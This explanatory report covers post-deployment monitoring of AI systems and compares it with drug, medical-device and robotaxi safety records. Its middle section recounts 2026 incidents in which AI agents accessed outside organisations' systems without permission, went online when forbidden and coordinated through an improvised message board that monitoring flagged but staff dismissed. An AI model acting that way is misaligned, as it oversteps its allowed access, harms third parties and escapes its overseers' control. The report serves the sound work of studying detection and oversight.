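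Analysing conversations in bulk can still reveal things that complaints never would. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December, so the same share would be about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot when something is this rare. For example, if the classifier wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

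### Outside researchers

People outside the company may look for failures that it doesn't want to find, but their access varies. Vadlamani and colleagues write that a company's own teams can inspect its models and training data, while trusted auditors get controlled access and regulators may get logs or documents. Academic researchers, campaigners and users can usually only send inputs to the system and study its outputs. They can show that a failure is possible, but they can't easily measure how often it happens to real users.

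Outsiders and developers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending in both groups. Both claims can be true of the same data, so better logs wouldn't have settled the dispute.

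Invited reviewers see only what the company lets them see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse how the agents had behaved. The request covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened that week, but the warning signs OpenAI had missed came in May and June. The public knows about those signs because OpenAI described them in its report.

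### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of the largest collections and, after merging duplicates, counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news stories automatically. AI wrote the summary in the monitor's entry on Anthropic's security incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026).

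Comparing such databases with an independent estimate helps show how much they miss. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, made one for conversations in which Americans sought help from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They took OpenAI's 0.15% figure, assumed it also applied to other companies' chatbots and to earlier months, and multiplied it by the share of bad answers in OpenAI's own tests.

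| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such help | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 were about individual people. Three described safety tests and three summarised many cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three separate cases remained after removing duplicates and summaries.

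The estimate of four million is probably much too high, because OpenAI measured the share of bad answers on conversations it called "challenging", and models presumably do better on ordinary ones. But even if the true number were 100 times smaller, there would have been 40,000 such conversations, and the database contains only six individual cases. Most of these conversations don't lead to a death or a lawsuit, so no journalist hears of them.

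The databases are also a poor guide to whether a system is getting safer. The number of entries grew sixfold in a year, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the total number of harmful responses rose by about 70%. They estimate that the share of conversations containing a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%, because use grew faster than harmful responses did. Given the uncertainty in their figures, they put the probability that use grew while each conversation became safer at 59%.

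News coverage affects the counts too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that public interest in AI raises the number of reported incidents, while familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. It suggests that underreporting is probably the larger effect. Aviation has the same problem despite its much older system of investigation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study that found news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent. It also cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

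According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a report can take days to months to reach a database. That is too slow to help a developer decide whether to roll back a release. A developer can still learn from the entries, for example by writing a test for a failure that only other companies have had.

### What a developer's logs leave out

Some harm happens after an AI system produces its output. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes biased outputs from the decisions people make with them, and from the effects of many such decisions on society. Speech recognition, for instance, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it for transcripts, the developer's log may contain a fluent sentence that the witness never said, and the harm comes later, when a judge relies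 on it. Raman and colleagues argue that the organisation using the software is better placed to notice such harm than the company that made the model.

The people harmed may not be users. Allmendinger and colleagues describe changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Someone reading individual searches would have seen people getting ordinary results, but the news sites could see the drop in their own visitor numbers.

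Other harms build up so slowly that no single conversation looks wrong. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing friends may enjoy every conversation. The developer could notice that the sessions are getting longer, but not that the person has stopped seeing friends. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event to report. Its cases came from journalists, lawyers, regulators and platforms, and none included a child's own account.

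Developers also have logs they are not allowed to read. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. If an online shop builds its assistant on another company's model, the model's developer may therefore never learn about the wrong refund advice unless the shop passes it on. An employer can likewise miss failures when its staff use personal accounts for work.

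Developers of open-weight models have no logs from private copies, so they learn about failures in those copies only if a user, researcher or journalist reports them. Marking a model's output so that others can trace it helps a little, but Rao and colleagues report that hostile users can easily remove the marks from text.

### How long detection took in 2026

Dates from several 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached external systems without permission show how long detection took. Unknown dates are blank.

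| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Google | May | | | Confirmed in September |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | | |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |

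Hugging Face quickly cut off the agents that entered its production systems. They got in on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, according to the company's timeline as relayed in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system.

OpenAI took longer to realise that the system was its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk the company gave. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July it began to investigate what they had done inside its own network. It contacted Hugging Face about its findings on 20 July, and only then learned that the two incidents were the same.

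Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI now says that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

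The monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but the staff who investigated didn't recognise how serious it was. Participants in the NIST workshops had described a similar weakness a year earlier, when they said it was unclear what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. The alert is easier to interpret in hindsight. To judge the staff's decision fairly, an outsider would need to know how many harmless alerts they were handling that week.

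OpenAI's disclosure of this incident prompted Anthropic to look for similar ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of these runs led to unauthorised access at three organisations. The review began on 23 July and had identified all three cases by the next day, but the earliest dated from April, so it was found roughly three months after it happened.

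The evidence was in the logs all along. A routine check of a random 1% of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. Searching every run worked much better once somebody knew what to look for. Anthropic says monitoring the logs as the tests ran would also have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic couldn't have relied on the victims to report the incidents either, because the two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. In one of the three cases, an outside service's automatic security system removed something about an hour after Claude published it, but Anthropic didn't learn of the incident until its own review.

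Most of these incidents arose in tests, training or internal use, so they don't show how well the companies monitor their products. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement about Hugging Face that it had switched off the classifiers that normally stop risky cyber activity, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic also ran its tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and OpenAI likewise claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe.

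Both claims are plausible, but each company judged its safeguards on a failure it already knew about. A stronger test would replay the incident among thousands of legitimate security tasks, with the same safeguards. It would also count false alarms, because a guardrail that flagged every security task would detect the incident.

The incidents reveal weaknesses that could easily affect products. A company can record a failure without anyone reading the record, and staff can investigate an alert and draw the wrong conclusion. The table contains only incidents that somebody eventually discovered. If another agent entered an outside system in April and nobody has noticed, that incident isn't in the table, so typical delays could be longer than the ones listed.

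### What the law asks of developers after release

A reporting law can't shorten the detection delay by itself, but it can make companies set up monitoring and tell somebody what they find. These are the main rules for AI in the EU, California and New York:

| Rule | Who has to comply | What they have to do | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Monitor the system after release | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
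| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, Measure 3.5 | Companies that sign it, for models with systemic risk | Monitor models after release, using internal and outside sources | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
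| California's SB 53 | A few developers of frontier models | Report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control to the state | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of frontier models | Report similar incidents to the state | January 2027 |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports of AI incidents as of May 2026.

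They also point out that neither the AI Act nor the code specifies how a company should analyse the data it collects. NIST's report documents what practitioners find difficult but sets no requirements. A company could therefore monitor its model with a grader whose recall is unknown. Regulators could ask for the recall, measured on a random sample of conversations the grader hadn't flagged.

Deadlines for reporting an incident generally start when the company becomes aware of it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have anything to report. Anthropic published its three cases six days after finding them, which would have met even a 15-day deadline, but the earliest case was about three months old by then.

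These laws don't cover many ordinary failures. The two state laws are about catastrophes and losses of control, and Mengesha and colleagues write that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have qualified unless someone had traced a death or a serious injury to it.

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. If one company reports that its shopping agent ordered the wrong medicine, another company with a similar agent may never hear of it and so never turn it into a test. Authorities could share such cases without names, but with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the failure.

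US securities law requires listed companies to publicly describe the risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors before and afterwards. For half of the incidents, the companies had never mentioned that type of risk, and they reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

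This means an outsider can't use the filings as a list of what went wrong. It isn't evidence that the companies broke the law, since a harm to other people may cost investors nothing. Requiring publication might still be worthwhile. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. But unlike a mine operator, who usually knows when a worker has been hurt, an AI developer may first have to search 141,006 logs to find out that something went wrong.

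## Longer records from medical AI and automated driving

Regulators have supervised drugs, medical devices and cars for much longer than chatbots, and the makers of all three must report certain failures. Records of these reports show how often a danger that testing had missed was discovered in use, how long it took to find and, in some cases, whether the repair worked.

### New drugs after approval

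Companies must test a new drug on patients before selling it in the United States. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. For 71 of the drugs, or 32%, a safety problem later led to at least one withdrawal, boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) or public safety announcement. Only three of the 123 such events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

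Trials miss these problems partly because they are small and short. Many have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to 0.3% of users, or 3,000 people in a million. A side effect that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial.

Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the trials probably stopped most drugs that were too dangerous to sell, and later use revealed rarer or slower harms. This is a good argument for using both trials and later monitoring, but not for relying on monitoring alone, because all of these drugs had been through trials first.

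A drug also stays the same while doctors learn about it, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months. If a chatbot harmed people only after four years of regular use, they would have talked to many versions by then, and the developer might never find out which ones caused the harm.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the US market with much less evidence than drugs do. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the usual route, 510(k), requires a company to show only that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company doesn't have to test how the product affects new patients. The older product may have been cleared the same way, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next.

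*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared a list of 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Of these events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. That percentage counts recall events, and one device can have many. Only 3.4% of devices had any recall within a year, and the figure was 8.2% after five years.

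Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This suggests more testing before release would have caught some of the faults, but a later study found a weaker link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device, they estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

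Hardware may explain part of the difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A clinical study of a scanner's AI wouldn't prevent a recall for overheating. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways. Together, the two studies are modest evidence that testing on patients prevents recalls.

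In Ren and colleagues' study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. This includes the months before hospitals started using a device and the time the company took to act after noticing a fault, so it doesn't measure how long the fault took to detect. The most common type of reported problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used them, including uses the manufacturer hadn't expected. A test that only feeds stored scans to the software would miss these problems.

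The recall data provide little evidence about whether repairs worked. Of the 182 recall events, 108 were still open when Lee and colleagues finished their study, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. An open recall may only mean that some hospitals haven't installed the correction yet. The recalled devices had an average of three recall events each. Failed repairs could explain this, but so could unrelated faults or several recall numbers for one problem.

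A low recall rate doesn't prove that a device is safe either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that adverse events had been reported for 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of such events, MAUDE, has many missing, vague or misleading entries on AI devices. MAUDE also has no place to record some of the main risks, such as training data that don't represent the patients. A nurse can report an electric shock from a device, but if an AI system misses a small tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and then nobody would know to report the error.

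### Monitoring plans, and what to do without diagnoses

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, who read the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices and counted how many contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Some companies may well monitor their products without mentioning it in those summaries, so the 9% reflects only what companies have told the public. But a hospital choosing between two products can't consider monitoring that a company has never described.

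Dolin and colleagues describe the monitoring that does happen as mostly manual and sporadic. The main difficulty is finding out whether the system was right. A diagnosis may arrive months after the AI's prediction, or never, and expert reviewers are expensive.

They propose starting with a check that needs no diagnoses. The hospital compares recent patients or images with those from before deployment, using a statistical test to see whether they differ by more than chance. If a hospital replaces its scanners, for example, the images change immediately, so the hospital knows to pay experts to check the AI's accuracy on some of them, including for groups of patients whose poor results could be hidden by an average.

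This saves work but can miss a change in what the right answer is. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the scans will look the same, but some of the AI's answers will be wrong. Chatbot developers could use the same check to notice when people start asking about different things. It wouldn't have helped the online shop when its return period changed, because customers were still asking the same questions. Dolin and colleagues don't claim that their method works for language models and leave that question for later research.

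### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, supplied a model that scored patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which didn't have FDA clearance.

Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had told hospitals to expect 76–83%.

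At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The alerts also usefully identified 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all those with sepsis) who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Epic and the researchers defined the start of sepsis differently, so their graders were partly different. Epic disputed the study's conclusions. The health news outlet STAT reported that Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Each hospital that does this has a slightly different model, so each needs its own test.

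Nurses and doctors had used the model for years by then. They could see that many alerts were false, but somebody had to compare its scores with the outcomes of thousands of patients to discover that it missed two-thirds of cases. The study appeared in June 2021, 20 months after the Michigan data ended. Any hospital with enough patients could have made the same comparison within its first year of using the model, or run the model silently before showing anyone its alerts.

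### Retesting after an update

A company that retrains an AI device may need the FDA's permission again. It can seek permission for planned updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application.

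Under a change control plan, the company has to show that an update does what it was meant to do and that the rest of the device still meets its specifications, which is a form of regression testing. The company also sets the passing standard in advance, and an update that misses it can't go out as a pre-authorised change. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had to decide how much weight to give their testers' doubts about GPT-4o when the launch was already close.

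Suppose a company plans to retrain its program for finding lung tumours on images from a new scanner. In the plan, the company might require the program to still find at least 88% of tumours in images from the old scanner, where it now finds 90%. A test set with 300 tumours would be too small to check this. The company would need a few thousand, or it could run the same images through both versions and count the negative flips, which are the tumours the old version found and the new one missed.

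A plan works well for changes that a company can describe beforehand. A chatbot developer can't list everything a new model will do differently, but it could still publish the standards for passing before running the tests. Whether these plans reduce harm is still unknown. Neither recall study compared devices with and without one.

### How far a car has to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how many test miles would show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show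 that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't establish safety before release by test driving alone. More frequent events take fewer miles to test. There were about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so by the same calculation, a company would have to drive only 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that its vehicles do at least as well.

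Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has since collected miles much faster than a test fleet could. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months, and 11 billion would take over a century.

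Both calculations also assume that the software never changes, but Waymo released an update with a new fault a few weeks after its cars passed 100 million miles.

### Waymo and the school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. In most places, other drivers must then stop and wait. Waymo's cars did this, but they also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), with the new predictions a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

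Waymo says the feature had not caused this problem before, so this was a regression. A test of the feature alone or of the predictions alone could easily have passed. To catch the fault, Waymo would have needed a test in which a car stops for a school bus and has to stay stopped.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known violation on 22 September, about a week after the new software had reached most of the fleet. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident.

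During October, Waymo's engineers noticed that violations had become more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars. The repair was finished eight weeks after the first known violation. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault in that time, and no collisions.

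That is fast compared with the medical recalls. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could update them itself, while the medical companies had to persuade thousands of hospitals to install an update. It also recognised the fault from its own data. But it let its cars keep driving near schools for weeks after the regulator started asking questions.

The violations continued after the fix. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo said it had repaired the software. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. An NHTSA official asked Waymo in an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it would stop driving in Austin at the start and end of the school day, as the district had requested. NHTSA formally demanded information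 on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo filed its recall a week later but prescribed no new repair, because every car already had the update.

By late January 2026, the Austin count had risen to 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before 20 August, the new software can't have been the only cause.

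One violation after the fix had a clearly different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

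A regression test for the September fault would have passed here, because the car stopped and didn't decide by itself to move. As with Claude's missing tokens, a better test would look for the symptom, in this case a car passing a bus whose signals are on. It would also include the remote assistants and their mistakes. Waymo could also require a second person's approval before the car overrides its decision to stop.

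Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations that school year, most of them by people. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the known violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the regulator wants to find out what caused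 the later incidents.

The fix may still have helped a lot, because the period before it lasted about two months and the period after it about twelve. If there had been 20 violations before the fix and 30 after, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters. Waymo's record since March also suggests an improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation without a citation wouldn't count.

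Waymo could have measured the effect quickly. Its safety chief told a television station that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If there were 3,000 a week and the old software failed in one of every 1,000, a single week without a violation would be fairly strong evidence that the rate had fallen. The count would have to be complete, though, and the violations in Austin became known largely because the buses carry cameras.

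Waymo has also had trouble with construction zones. Earlier in 2026 it recalled its software because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a repair. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then filed another recall over closed lanes and was still working on the remedy. Waymo loses business by keeping its cars off freeways, but the restriction protects people before anyone understands the fault.

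### How well the comparison fits chatbots

Medical devices and robotaxis have narrower uses than chatbots. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older AI program that finds lung cancer on a CT scan. The program does nothing else, so its developer has one task to test. A general-purpose model can look for breast cancer, summarise a conversation with a patient and do thousands of other things. The researchers, most of them Google employees, think monitoring based on complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to be enough for such models in health care.

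Failures are also easier to define for a robotaxi than for a chatbot. Texas law forbids passing a school bus with its signals on, and video usually shows whether a car did so. No law specifies how much a chatbot may flatter someone who wants to leave their job. Chatbot developers have to choose their own definition of failure, and a company that chooses a narrow one will find fewer failures.

OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on servers they control, much as Waymo controls its fleet, so they can replace a faulty version even faster than Waymo updates its cars. This gives them an advantage over makers of medical devices, but developers who publish a model's weights give it up.

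Reporting duties differ more, since those for general-purpose AI are newer and mainly cover severe incidents. But experience with medical AI shows that mandatory reporting can produce a database that lacks much of the important information. Outsiders were decisive in several of these cases. Researchers with data on patient outcomes exposed the sepsis model's weakness, and a media report prompted the first school bus investigation.

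Chatbots have so many conversations that a fault a hospital would see once a year might occur every hour, which gives developers more chances to learn from it. Many of the failures are also less serious than a car driving past a child, so developers can tolerate more of them while they learn. Waymo had a precise definition of its fault, control of every car, video evidence and a regulator asking questions, and its first fix still wasn't enough. A chatbot developer with vaguer definitions and no outside observers has less reason to assume that a dangerous fault is gone after a repair.

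Businesses that use chatbots can sometimes find failures in records kept independently of the chatbot. The online shop's warehouse logs every return it refuses, whether or not the customer complains. If the shop matched those refusals with the assistant's conversations each week, it could count how often the assistant had promised a refund that the policy didn't allow, and see whether the number fell after a repair.
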